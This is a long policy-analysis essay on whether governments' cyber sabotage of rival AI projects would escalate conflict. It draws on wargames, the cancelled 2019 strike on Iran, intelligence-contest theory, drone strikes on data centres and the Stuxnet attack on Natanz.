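Schneider had also studied six war games played between 2011 and 2016. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Schneider reported that in five of them players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had already caused destruction. Players were more willing to put nuclear systems on alert than to launch a cyberattack, and they repeatedly cited fear of escalation. They showed restraint because they thought cyberattacks were dangerous, which complicates the view that cyber operations are safe. A state practicing brinkmanship can use that shared belief in danger.

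Players behaved differently in a later and much larger study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Its wargame had 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour seized a border region, and in the second it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four groups, which differed only in whether each side could use a cyberattack to stop the other from launching its nuclear weapons. They deliberately made this attack more effective than a real one would probably be.

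| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert (first scenario) | Used the cyberattack (second scenario) | Used nuclear weapons (second scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can attack | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only the team can attack | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Only the neighbour can attack | 28% | Not offered | 0% |
| Neither side can attack | 28% | Not offered | 0% |

The nuclear percentages represent a handful of teams, but the pattern contradicts many scholars' expectation that a state with vulnerable command systems would fire first, before it lost the ability to fire at all. Vulnerable teams without a cyberattack of their own often became more cautious because they doubted that their weapons would work. Teams that had a cyberattack took greater risks, and nineteen teams planned to combine it with other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, such as air strikes. Only four teams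 planned such attacks without it.

These results weaken one part of Borghard and Lonergan's case. Uncertain effects restrain a government only if its leaders take the uncertainty seriously. Players were told explicitly that nobody knew how long the cyberattack would work or how long the access would last, but most teams that had the cyberattack available used it in the second scenario. Just over 30% of the teams without it still included one in their plans. Many players chose a cyberattack because they considered it less escalatory than other options, and then built a more aggressive plan around it.

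Some vulnerable teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or handed the decision to automated systems, so that a cyberattack could not disarm them. One team planned to tell its neighbour that local commanders would respond even to a successful attack on the command system by launching nuclear weapons. This is what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, created here by the potential victim of the cyberattack. Because no live opponent took part, the game shows only what teams planned, not how an exchange would have unfolded.

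Sabotaging an AI data centre would not normally disable anyone's nuclear forces, so the percentages do not apply to it, but governments might be similarly overconfident about it. A government that believed it could reliably stop a rival's training run with a cyberattack might take a harder line in other ways too, and then discover that the sabotage had failed.

In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, looked at what happens when cyberattacks kill people. Senior experts played members of the US cabinet in three separate games. In the first, an attack on the power grid, probably by Russia, indirectly caused a few deaths. In the second, an attack on a Chicago water plant, probably by China, poisoned thousands of people and killed some of them. In the third, Iran breached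 the Hoover Dam and killed thousands.

The players facing Russia and China looked for a response that would hurt without escalating, and uncertainty about the culprit slowed them down. Those facing Iran immediately wanted military strikes. They used the word "kinetic", military jargon for physical force, 20 times, versus six times in the China game and twice in the Russia game. This may have been because the Iranian attack was the deadliest, because Iran was the weakest opponent, or because only in that game had US intelligence identified the attacker with high confidence. Harding and colleagues want to run more games that vary these factors separately.

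The games illustrate the shortage of ready tools. Experts playing the heads of US cyber and intelligence agencies told the other players that an attack on Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare, which frustrated those who had assumed such options were ready. The players also disagreed about whether indirect deaths made the grid attack an act of war. Harding and colleagues assume there would be no such doubt about a bomb that killed a dozen people in Chicago.

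When the organisers asked whether the attacker's intentions mattered, most players in all three games said they did not. A state that cut the power to a rival's data centre and accidentally killed hospital patients might therefore gain little by explaining that it had only meant to delay a training run.

### Whether past restraint reflects deterrence

Governments may also have avoided the most damaging cyberattacks, which were the most likely to cause escalation, because they feared what would follow. If so, the absence of escalation does not show that the danger was small.

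In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) used a wargame called Tantalus to look for deterrence directly. Each player chose an action, received any relevant threats from the others, and could then change the plan. This let the researchers see attacks that players had planned and then abandoned. Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats deterred planned cyber operations about as well as they deterred planned conventional attacks.

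Deterrence could therefore explain some of the restraint in the historical record, though how much is unclear. Players made far fewer threats when they expected a cyber operation, apparently because they thought hacking was inevitable. If real governments have been equally passive about everyday hacking, deterrence probably explains little of the restraint in that kind of hacking. It may explain more of the restraint in attacking power grids or military command systems, because governments hardly need to say they would retaliate for such attacks.

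Booth and Reddie also found that threats of cyber punishment changed players' plans less often than nuclear threats did. That counts against any version of MAIM that relies on cyber threats to deter the way nuclear weapons do, but it matters less for sabotage meant only to delay a project.

The cases that would settle the argument have not occurred. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* stressed in 2022 that policymakers had no direct experience to go on. In the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider observed that there is little data on cyber operations in nuclear crises but plenty on cyber operations elsewhere, and recommended reasoning from that evidence instead of from analogies with Pearl Harbor or 9/11. This is sensible if analysts allow for the difference in stakes. *The Escalation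 Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the effect of a cyber operation depends on geopolitical conditions, so the same intrusion might ease tensions in one year and start a conflict in another.

### What AI changes

Borghard and Lonergan wrote when skilled people had to do most of the work of breaking into a network. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) why cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers struggle to predict the results with confidence, complex secrecy rules get in their way, and they cannot assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI agents, which can pursue a goal with some independence, to affect all three constraints but mainly to make up for the shortage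 of experts.

Tests at RAND suggest how fast this is happening. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. In RAND's earlier work on this question, access to AI tools did not significantly improve people's performance, and they almost never completed the harder tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI agents with humans and found that the AI available by April 2026 had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely accessible, even to people with no special expertise.

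Major powers already have experts, so they would mostly gain more ways into a rival's systems. Suppose that each hidden way in has a 30% chance of still working when a government wants to use it. With ten independent ways in, the government would have a 97% chance that at least one works. If all ten relied on the same software flaw, however, a single update could close them all.

AI may also help a government find enough different software flaws to spread its access across them, so that no single update would cut it off entirely. RAND cites industry reports that models are increasingly able to help analyse such flaws and write code to exploit them.

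Defenders also use AI. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how it could help overstretched security teams detect intruders, find and repair weaknesses, and respond to incidents more quickly. Leading AI companies, the targets that matter for MAIM, would presumably be among the first to benefit. Attackers may therefore find more ways in but lose each of them sooner. Which effect is larger could depend heavily on the target. An AI company can repair its own code overnight, but the industrial controllers that manage cooling in its data centres may run old software for years.

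If new access becomes easy to gain, a government also gives up less by using its existing access for an attack. It can lose one route into a rival's network and expect its AI agents to find another. The intelligence it collected through that route will be harder to replace, because an attack may still prompt the victim to move its most sensitive work elsewhere.

AI seems less likely to make the effects of sabotage predictable than to help attackers get in. An AI agent might help an attacker simulate a target's systems, but it would still need accurate details of how those systems fit together. Training runs are also hard to predict, so an attacker could become quite sure of getting in and still not know whether the damage would delay the rival by an afternoon or half a year.

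AI does not obviously make governments more willing to answer modest damage with missiles. It might make them less willing, because the dangerous case for Borghard and Lonergan is a state that wants to escalate but has no good cyber option, and AI could supply one. But AI would also shorten the pauses that they expected to cool a crisis. If AI agents can replace lost access to a network within hours, leaders may face a second attack before they have worked out who was behind the first. The conflict might then move too fast for either government to control, even if it stayed inside computer networks.

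## Cyberattacks as a substitute for force

Some scholars think cyber operations can prevent wars, because a government under pressure to retaliate against a rival can hack it instead of bombing it. If they are right, cyber sabotage could make a conflict over AI less dangerous, but it would also weaken the fear of war that brinkmanship relies on.

People who hold this view often treat three separate claims as one: that cyberattacks do not cause escalation, that governments use them in place of military strikes, and that they help to end crises. In the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano say that cyber operations do not push leaders towards military force, and in the next sentence describe them as "offramps" for great powers. But a cyberattack that avoids escalation may not have replaced a strike, since no government may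 have been planning one, and a cyberattack that does replace a strike can still fail to ease the dispute. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that cyber operations carry limited escalation risks in a nuclear crisis, but warns that misusing them as signals could do more harm than good.

The claims also need different evidence. A long record of hacking without war supports only the claim about escalation. Showing that a cyberattack replaced a strike requires evidence that the strike was likely and that the cyber option made it less likely. Showing that a cyberattack helped end a crisis requires knowing how the other side interpreted it.

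### Signalling a wish to settle

The Lonergans set out the argument about ending crises in *Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises* (2022). An accommodative signal combines resolve with reassurance. The sender shows a rival that its behaviour has consequences, but also that the sender would like to stop there.

In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis*, Erica Lonergan explains that the features that make cyberattacks poor tools of coercion also make them suitable for this purpose. They let a president be seen to act, but they harm the target much less than bombing and do not kill anyone directly. They are also deniable and hard for the public to see, so the target's leaders can absorb the attack without facing demands for revenge.

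Cyberattacks are also attractive because their effects can be reversible. An attacker that has locked a database can unlock it if the target backs down. The Atlantic Council noted in 2022 that US military doctrine suggests reversible effects carry a lower risk of retaliation.

Deniability makes cyber operations harder to use as signals, because a signal works only if the target notices it. American officials have worked around this by talking anonymously to reporters. In early 2024, after Iranian-backed militants killed three US service members, officials told NBC News in advance that the response would include cyber operations. Lonergan thinks this was probably the first time the United States had warned of a coming cyberattack. The warning was too vague for Iran to know what to protect.

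Deniability may also do less to calm a dispute than the argument implies. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, ran survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy. Some cadets read about attacks that the aggressor could deny, because it had used hackers or a proxy group, and others read about attacks that it could not. Cadets who faced a deniable attack were more likely to want to escalate, but they chose less intense responses. Sukin and Hedgecock's explanation is that after a mild attack, a government can go a little further than its rival did without risking much, whereas after a severe one the next step could be ruinous. If leaders think as the cadets did, a deniable cyberattack may keep a dispute small without ending it.

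### The cancelled air strike on Iran

The best-known case is from June 2019. In the preceding weeks, the United States had blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers and sent more forces to the region. On 20 June, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth about $220 million. President Trump ordered air strikes and then called them off. He wrote on Twitter that a general had told him 150 people would die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

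News organisations soon reported that the United States had carried out cyber operations against Iran. The fullest account is in *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, by Valeriano and Jensen. One operation hit databases that Iran used to track ships, and another reportedly disabled missile sites. The United States probably also published some of Iran's malicious code so defenders could prepare for it. Washington did not publicly claim responsibility. Iran did not respond with violence, and the immediate crisis passed.

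For this to count as substitution, the air strike must have been a real prospect. It clearly was, since Trump had ordered it. The cyber option must also have made the strike less likely, which is harder to establish. Trump said he cancelled the strike because 150 people were expected to die, so he might have cancelled it even without a cyber option. But having one could still have made cancelling easier, because in Valeriano and Jensen's view, doing nothing would have made Trump look weak to his supporters.

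Substitution also requires that the cyber operations were an alternative to the strike. If the Pentagon had planned to launch both together, Trump cancelled only part of a combined attack. The reported operation against missile sites fits that explanation well, because it would have left Iran more exposed to aircraft. Valeriano and Jensen themselves describe the operations as preparation for possible military action. They also concede that in a case like this, leaders might have settled on a cyber operation before the crisis began.

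It is harder still to show that the hacking ended the crisis. Trump had said publicly that he called off an air strike to spare Iranian lives, which was a much clearer sign of restraint than a damaged database. Iran may have held back because of that announcement, or because it had never wanted a war.

The calm did not last either. In December 2019 a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia and then killed Iran's most prominent general, Qasem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at US bases, injuring more than 100 soldiers. Valeriano and Jensen treat this as a separate crisis because six months had passed. That is fair when judging whether the cyber operations made the June crisis worse, but the later violence suggests that they delayed further fighting and did little to resolve the dispute.

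In 2024, after losing three soldiers, the United States bombed Iranian-backed forces over several days and reportedly carried out cyber operations as well. Lonergan suggests that it combined the two because more was at stake than in June 2019, when it had lost an unmanned aircraft. Two cases cannot prove a rule, but these suggest that cyber operations replace force most easily when a government can accept a mild response.

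### Israel's strike on Hamas hackers

In May 2019, a few weeks before the Iran crisis, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. Its military said it had already blocked a Hamas cyberattack, so the bombing wasn't needed to stop that attack. Israel responded to hacking with force even though it had excellent hackers of its own.

Israel and Hamas were already exchanging air strikes and rockets, however, so bombing one more building did not escalate the conflict. Hamas was also much less able to hit back than Iran, which could have attacked US troops and shipping across the region. The two cases suggest that leaders prefer hacking when they are still trying to avoid a fight and the opponent could hurt them badly. Both conditions would normally hold between the United States and China, but they would hold less well if the two were already fighting over something else,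 such as Taiwan.

### Experiments on cyber options

Valeriano and Jensen also ran an experiment in which 400 people, about half students and a quarter military, advised one of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. They randomly varied whether participants had cyber options and whether the rival seemed to be using cyber operations. Each participant first stated a general preference and then picked three responses from a menu.

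| Cyber options available? | Rival using cyber operations? | Initially preferred to de-escalate | Chose a more escalatory package than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41% | 29% |
| No | Yes | 44% | 48% |
| Yes | No | 57% | 30% |
| No | No | 28% | 41% |

Participants with cyber options chose milder packages in both situations. This is decent evidence that having cyber options can moderate a response, but the researchers decided how escalatory each option was, and a real opponent might have ranked them differently.

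The evidence that participants swapped military options for cyber ones is weaker. When the rival was not using cyber operations, 52% of escalatory choices involved a cyber option, but half of the available options were cyber options, so choosing at random would have produced about the same share. When the rival was using cyber operations, the share fell to 17%. Participants seem to have avoided hacking a rival that was prepared for it, as any leading AI power would be.

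Valeriano and Jensen expected states to use cyber operations more often as complements to other measures, such as sanctions or troop movements. Their experiment does not really show this either. Almost every participant combined several kinds of measure, and the few who escalated in the groups with cyber options combined fewer kinds than the rest.

In the Atlantic Council's 2022 brief, Michael Fischerkeller raised a more basic objection to this research. Participants stated their initial preference before they saw their options, so the preference cannot show that cyber options calmed them. The research also did not measure whether the other side would become calmer. Fischerkeller then checked the historical data on cyber disputes between rivals and found that none of the disputes involved a crisis in the usual sense, with important interests at stake, little time and a heightened chance of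 war. The data therefore describe everyday competition, and extending them to a crisis is risky.

Fischerkeller also thinks reversibility can backfire. Schelling held that the advantage in a crisis often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A government that uses a cyberattack it can easily undo gives itself a way out, so it may seem to lack commitment, and its opponent may then push harder. Fischerkeller considers this especially likely in a crisis over Taiwan, because many in Beijing believe the United States is in decline.

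This is hard to reconcile with Fischerkeller's use of Schneider's war games, in which players held back from cyberattacks because they found them frightening. The same attack can hardly look both weak and frightening to the same opponent, but an attacker may not know in advance how the opponent will see it. That uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that cyberattacks can reliably signal a wish to settle.

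### Four mechanisms

In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Jason Healey and Robert Jervis tried to reconcile the optimists and the pessimists, and described four mechanisms by which cyber operations can ease or escalate a dispute.

| Mechanism | When it operates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure Release | Relative peace, or both sides strongly want to limit the conflict | States use cyber operations instead of force |
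| Spark | Tension in cyberspace, over stakes that states increasingly see as vital | A cyberattack causes a wider crisis |
| Pull Out the Big Guns | Frequent geopolitical crises | The threat of war leads states to attempt more aggressive cyberattacks |
| Escalation Inversion | An acute crisis in which war seems likely | States launch cyberattacks early, bringing war closer |

Only Pressure Release is stabilising, and Healey and Jervis use the cancelled strike on Iran as their main example of it. They believe Pressure Release has dominated since 1991 because the major powers have mostly wanted to avoid fighting each other. If so, cyber conflict may have stayed calm more because world politics was calm than because of anything about hacking.

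Spark depends on cyber conflict becoming steadily more intense, and they think it has. The US military's central cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018, and operations that once seemed risky became routine. Their evidence for the growth of cyber forces is stronger than their evidence for the danger of war, because states can hack each other far more often without coming closer to fighting.

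In the Escalation Inversion, the qualities that usually make cyberattacks safe start to make them dangerous. Hidden access may not last, so a government that expects a war has reason to use it at once. The attack kills nobody directly, so leaders may order it when they would not order a bombing. But a victim that also expects war may take it as the first strike. Healey and Jervis compare the pressure to move first with the mobilisation timetables of 1914. They add that whether a surprise cyberattack would work matters little as long as leaders believe it might.

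The scheme is hard to test. June 2019 looks like an acute crisis, since a president had ordered air strikes and both sides had forces in the region. Healey and Jervis can still class it as Pressure Release if both governments strongly wanted to limit the conflict, but outsiders know this mainly because the conflict stayed limited. To use the scheme for prediction, an analyst would have to judge, before the crisis ended, how much each side wanted to avoid war.

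The effect of sabotaging an AI project depends on the conditions in which it happens. Sabotage that slowed an ordinary commercial model during a diplomatic thaw could work as Pressure Release. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a different situation, in which a government believes that its rival is about to gain lasting dominance and that it will soon lose the chance to interfere. This closely resembles the Escalation Inversion, and the experience of 2019 would be a poor guide to it.

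### Whether cyber and military operations go together

Statistical work gives little support to the idea that governments regularly choose between hacking and force. Kostyuk and Gartzke's *Fighting in Cyberspace* (2024) combined a dataset of cyber incidents between rival states with one of military disputes. Their earlier essay, *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022), summarised the result that from 2000 to 2010 states rarely used cyber operations to replace or support military ones, and mostly used the two separately.

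They give two reasons. Hackers struggle to have access to a network ready when an army needs it. Hacking and force also serve different aims, since hackers can steal a design or sway an election but cannot occupy a province.

They did find what they call indirect substitution, in which a country takes part in more cyber conflict and less conventional conflict as its internet access grows. They think this is because information has become more valuable compared with land. This is a slow change in what states compete over, and it does not give a president an alternative to a planned air strike.

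Their data also stop in 2010, before most major powers had set up cyber commands. Sabotage of an AI project may be an exception to their pattern, because a government that wants to stop a training run is targeting a computer system, which hackers can reach. Kostyuk and Gartzke accept that states have occasionally used hacking instead of force in such cases, and they regard the sabotage at Natanz as a substitute for Israeli air strikes.

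Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested both ideas. Before it began, a senior Biden administration official suggested that Moscow might choose a sweeping cyber and disinformation campaign instead of invading. In January 2022 hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites, and Microsoft found malware designed to corrupt files on government computers. In February hackers disrupted Ukraine's largest commercial bank, which restored its services within hours. Kostyuk and Gartzke infer that the Kremlin had tried for eight years to get its way through hacking and invaded when that failed. This is a guess about Russian thinking, but if correct, hacking was a weak substitute that delayed the use of force without preventing it.

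On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a cyberattack disrupted Viasat, a satellite internet service that Ukraine's military relied on heavily. The timing suggests that Russia wanted the attack to help its troops, although Kostyuk and Gartzke judge that it and later attacks had little strategic effect. Earlier research found even less coordination between cyberattacks and fighting. Kostyuk and Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) found that hackers on both sides of the earlier fighting in Ukraine struggled even to respond to events on the battlefield. In Syria, the timing of cyberattacks was unrelated to the fighting.

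Armies sometimes combine cyberattacks with force. Kostyuk and Dainotti (2026) found that internet disruption in the Russia-Ukraine war was more likely during mobile offensives. When the front was static, armies had more reason to leave the network running so they could use it for coordination, intelligence or deception.

Russia's cyberattacks on civilian services also failed as coercion. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that they had backfired by rallying Ukrainians and their foreign supporters. Repeated cyberattacks on a government's data centres might likewise make it more determined to finish its AI project.

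### Drone strikes on data centres

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 shows that substituting cyberattacks for force can fail to prevent war. The United States had more practice than almost any other state at hacking Iran instead of bombing it. Cyber operations may have replaced an air strike in 2019, but they did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme and its regional allies.

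Attackers have also used drones against computing sites in both that war and the one in Ukraine. Connor Martin describes these attacks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026). In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data held only at two of these sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies.

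In October, Ukraine hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around. The sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which ran on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Within days Ukraine also struck a data centre that Russia's largest bank was building.

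To substitute for attacks like these, a cyberattack would have to do similar damage. A hacker can wipe a disk or shut down the cooling, but the owner can usually reload the data and restart the machines, whereas a drone can destroy chips that the owner may not be able to replace. Hacking might therefore be enough for a state that wants to delay a rival by a few months, but it might not be enough for one that wants to keep a rival from competing for years. Even physical destruction has limits, as Amazon's customers found. An AI developer could carry on if it had copies of its model elsewhere and enough spare computing power.

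The strikes are weaker evidence of how states would behave in peacetime. Iran and Ukraine were already at war and had little reason to look for a gentler option. The United States and China would have to start or risk a war to carry out similar strikes on each other. Still, Ukraine bombed data centres in a nuclear-armed state, which makes the threat of missile strikes behind MAIM somewhat more credible.

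### A safer exit or a cheaper attack

Being able to hack when bombing seems too dangerous makes a crisis safer, but it also makes a state's threats less frightening. Suppose Washington launches a cyberattack, demands that Beijing halt a training run, and hints at worse to come. Beijing may reason that Washington will always prefer another cyberattack to a missile, and decide to repair the damage and carry on with the run.

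This assumes that the victim recognises the attack as the milder choice, but the victim may compare it with being left alone rather than with the air strike the attacker decided against. Trump announced in 2019 that he had called off a strike on Iran, so Iran knew what it had been spared. A government that had secretly corrupted a rival's training run could signal restraint in the same way only by admitting the sabotage and convincing the victim that it had seriously considered something worse.

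Governments may also use cyberattacks more if the attacks seem safe. Healey and Jervis, discussing Kreps and Schneider's survey, argue that a hostile government could see the public's restraint after a cyberattack as an invitation to attack, though optimists find that restraint reassuring. Leaders who believe that cyber conflict will stay stable whatever they do may act carelessly and destabilize it.

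Cyberattacks can therefore replace some bombings and still increase the overall risk of war. In an invented example, a state without a cyber option would bomb its rival's data centres in 10% of disputes, and each bombing would carry a 20% risk of a wider war. The risk per dispute would be 2%. If a cyber option cut the chance of bombing to 2%, but the state used it once in every dispute at a 1% risk of war each time, the total would fall to about 1.4%. If the state used it three times in every dispute, the total would rise to about 3.4%, even though bombing had become much rarer.

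AI could increase the number of attacks by making each one easier to prepare. The danger would then come from many small decisions that each seemed safer than the alternative.

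## Cyber conflict as an intelligence contest, and the test of Natanz

Intelligence services have long robbed and sabotaged one another, usually without starting wars. *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (Rovner, 2019) argues that most cyber conflict belongs to this tradition. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, had just spent a year as a scholar-in-residence at the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. If Rovner is right, a government trying to predict how cyber sabotage of AI would play out should study the history of spying more than the theory of nuclear crises.

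### Rovner's thesis

Rovner defines an intelligence contest by five elements. Rivals race to collect more and better information, and to exploit it to improve their relative position. They covertly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances, and they use sabotage to disable each other's capabilities. They also preposition assets to collect intelligence if a conflict breaks out. This prepositioning is for spying, whereas the access that the Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon gained to US infrastructure was for disruption. The thesis covers sabotage as well as spying, though people sometimes summarise it as "cyber conflict is just spying".

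A military contest, by contrast, is a test of physical power. States display their forces in peacetime to deter enemies and reassure allies, and if the balance is still unclear, they may fight to settle it. An intelligence contest is mostly secret and has no clear end point. Even someone who could read everything two rival services had collected would struggle to say which was winning, because a service may misunderstand what it has stolen or fail to use it, and its leaders may ignore it.

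Rovner (2020), in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, calls deterrence "mostly irrelevant" to an intelligence contest, because no mix of threats and promises will stop a rival service from collecting information. Rovner explains that nobody believes a state will answer espionage with violence, which may be why small states have spied on large ones for centuries. Better defences do not deter attackers for long either, because trying again is easy. Covert action is also hard to deter when the culprit stays hidden, and states may quietly tolerate each other's covert campaigns as a safer substitute for war.

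Rovner also claims there is little evidence that threats short of physical force change anyone's behaviour, and that victims of cyberattacks have been surprisingly tolerant. If cyber threats have little coercive value, saboteurs cannot frighten the owner of an AI project into stopping, which counts against MAIM. Rovner's claim that deterrence is irrelevant also counts against MAIM, because it would mean the owner cannot frighten saboteurs away.

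Rovner makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, which he thinks states can deter. Such attacks threaten serious harm to civilians and would invite a "ferocious response", so threats of retaliation are believable. The attacks probably also take a lot of time, money and organisation, which gives an adversary reason to hesitate.

Secretly degrading a training run, one step on the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would be an ordinary move in Rovner's contest. Attacking the power plants near a data centre, another step, would probably fall under his exemption. An attack on the data centre alone is harder to classify. It might hurt no civilians, but a government that considered the project vital could still respond ferociously. AI may also make deterrence weaker than Rovner expects, because adversaries have less reason to hesitate once an attack takes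 fewer resources to prepare.

Rivals in an intelligence contest can come to accept limits. During the Cold War, Soviet and American services expected aggressive methods from each other but left family members alone. Rovner suggests three signs of similar rules in cyberspace: states would attack private firms less often, damaging high-profile attacks would become rare, and attackers would tailor their code not to spread to other systems. An AI rivalry would strain such rules from the start, because most of the important targets are private firms.

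### Spying, sabotage and scale

In *Policy Roundtable* (2020), Chesney, Smeets and colleagues debated whether cyber conflict is an intelligence contest, in essays for the Texas National Security Review. Michael Warner, US Cyber Command's historian, objected that cyber operations have outgrown intelligence work. Secrecy used to keep covert action small, but the internet has largely removed that limit. By the end of the 2016 US election, for example, Russia's Internet Research Agency could reach millions of Americans through social media. Warner also thinks the most serious cyber conflicts are ideological struggles between liberal and anti-liberal states, and resemble a cold war more than a contest between spies.

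Jon Lindsay, then at the University of Toronto, defended the intelligence view. He defines intelligence as "secret statecraft" and argues that doing much more of it does not change how it works. A state using intelligence methods deceives its rival into acting against its own interests, by getting it to trust a disloyal colleague or a corrupted program, whereas deterrence relies on open warnings. Lindsay adds that Cyber Command has institutional reasons to describe its work in military terms, since a new command needs its own mission to win money and authority. That may explain why the command prefers another theory, but the theory could still be right.

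Lindsay's side of this argument fits the sabotage of AI projects better. A saboteur would have to tamper with a handful of well-guarded projects and deceive each one separately, which is very different from sending messages to millions of voters.

Another objection is more serious for AI rivalry. *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (Poznansky, 2021) accepts the idea of an intelligence contest but argues that it combines two activities that work differently. Espionage acquires information that a state may use later, while covert action, such as sabotage, directly produces an effect. Spies need secrecy to keep their access, whereas sponsors of covert action hide their role mainly for political reasons, such as avoiding escalation. Rivals often notice covert action anyway, so a sponsor can also use it to show resolve.

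A government that spies can hardly punish others for spying, but it can object to sabotage with less embarrassment. So the long history of small states spying on large ones is a poor guide to how Beijing would react if it found that Washington had ruined a training run.

Rovner's wording on sabotage has changed. In 2019, Rovner described the contest as including efforts to disable an adversary's capabilities in general. In the roundtable, Rovner refers only to disabling its *intelligence* capabilities, which would exclude an attack on a uranium plant or an AI project. But both essays give the attack on Natanz as an example, so the broader version seems closer to what Rovner means.

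The debate grew into a book, *Deter, Disrupt, or Deceive* (2023), edited by Chesney and Smeets, with chapters on several countries. Mark Peters, who reviewed it for Air University Press, noted that the contributors did not agree on the central question and complained that they neglected physical effects such as those of Stuxnet. By Peters's account, the chapter by Lyu Jinghua, a retired Chinese officer, treats cyber operations as legitimate if they help China grow without physically destroying a rival's assets. Many other governments regard the theft of company secrets as just as harmful as a physical attack. If officials in Beijing agree with Lyu, China and the United States have not settled even the basic rules. Beijing might consider copying an AI model legitimate and wrecking a data centre unacceptable, while Washington objected to both.

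*On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (RUSI, a London defence think tank, 2023) questions whether the concept applies beyond a small group of cyber powers, since many other states may care more about watching their own citizens. This is a fair criticism of a general theory, but it hardly affects the rivalry between the United States and China.

### Persistent engagement

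Since 2018, Cyber Command has followed an approach called persistent engagement, which means contesting adversaries continuously instead of waiting to respond to attacks. In the roundtable, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett set out a theory that supports it. Computer networks are interconnected, they argue, so states are in constant contact with everyone who might exploit them. These networks have many weaknesses but also recover well, so a state can exploit them on a large scale without much fear of bringing the whole system down. In their view, a state that waits will lose ground, so each state has to keep the initiative by exploiting its rivals' weaknesses and reducing its own.

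Fischerkeller and Harknett think states mostly use cyber operations to take things, and seldom to bargain. They call the typical result a cyber fait accompli, a limited gain at a target's expense that the attacker keeps because the target does not notice the loss or cannot or will not respond. One such gain may matter little, but a long campaign could shift the balance of power. Their main example is North Korea, which a United Nations panel estimated in 2019 had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes by stealing from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The thefts helped the country withstand sanctions without having to persuade anyone to lift them.

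North Korea's thefts are good evidence that hacking can have strategic results without coercion. But stolen money is easier to use than stolen designs. Rovner points out that reverse-engineering a technology is much harder than stealing the plans, and that China has had mixed results in turning stolen information into military strength. The weights of an AI model are more like money, because a thief with enough chips can run the model immediately, though the thief may still lack the know-how to build the next one.

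Sabotage could add up in the same way. If a state secretly set its rival back a month six times in a year, the rival would make only half a year's progress. The balance between them would change even though neither had threatened the other.

The two schools agree that most cyber competition will stay below the level of armed conflict. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this "agreed competition", because states limit themselves when they can gain a lot without fighting. But states have less reason to respect these limits if they expect to lose something vital, and Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would put them at risk of such a loss.

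### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

The closest precedent for sabotaging a rival's AI project is the attack on Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the kind that can fuel a reactor or, at much higher concentrations, a bomb. The United States and Israel created the Stuxnet malware to slow this work. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), the developers tested it in the United States in early 2006, President George W. Bush authorised the operation after seeing the results, and a Dutch mole secretly installed the code in Iran in the autumn of 2007. The attackers wanted to cause gradual damage that engineers could not explain, and so gain time to bring Iran back to negotiations.

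An early version of Stuxnet closed valves on some of the centrifuges while hiding the attack from the plant's monitoring system. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that this version attacked only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a section of the plant. This could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough of them to make the operators suspicious.

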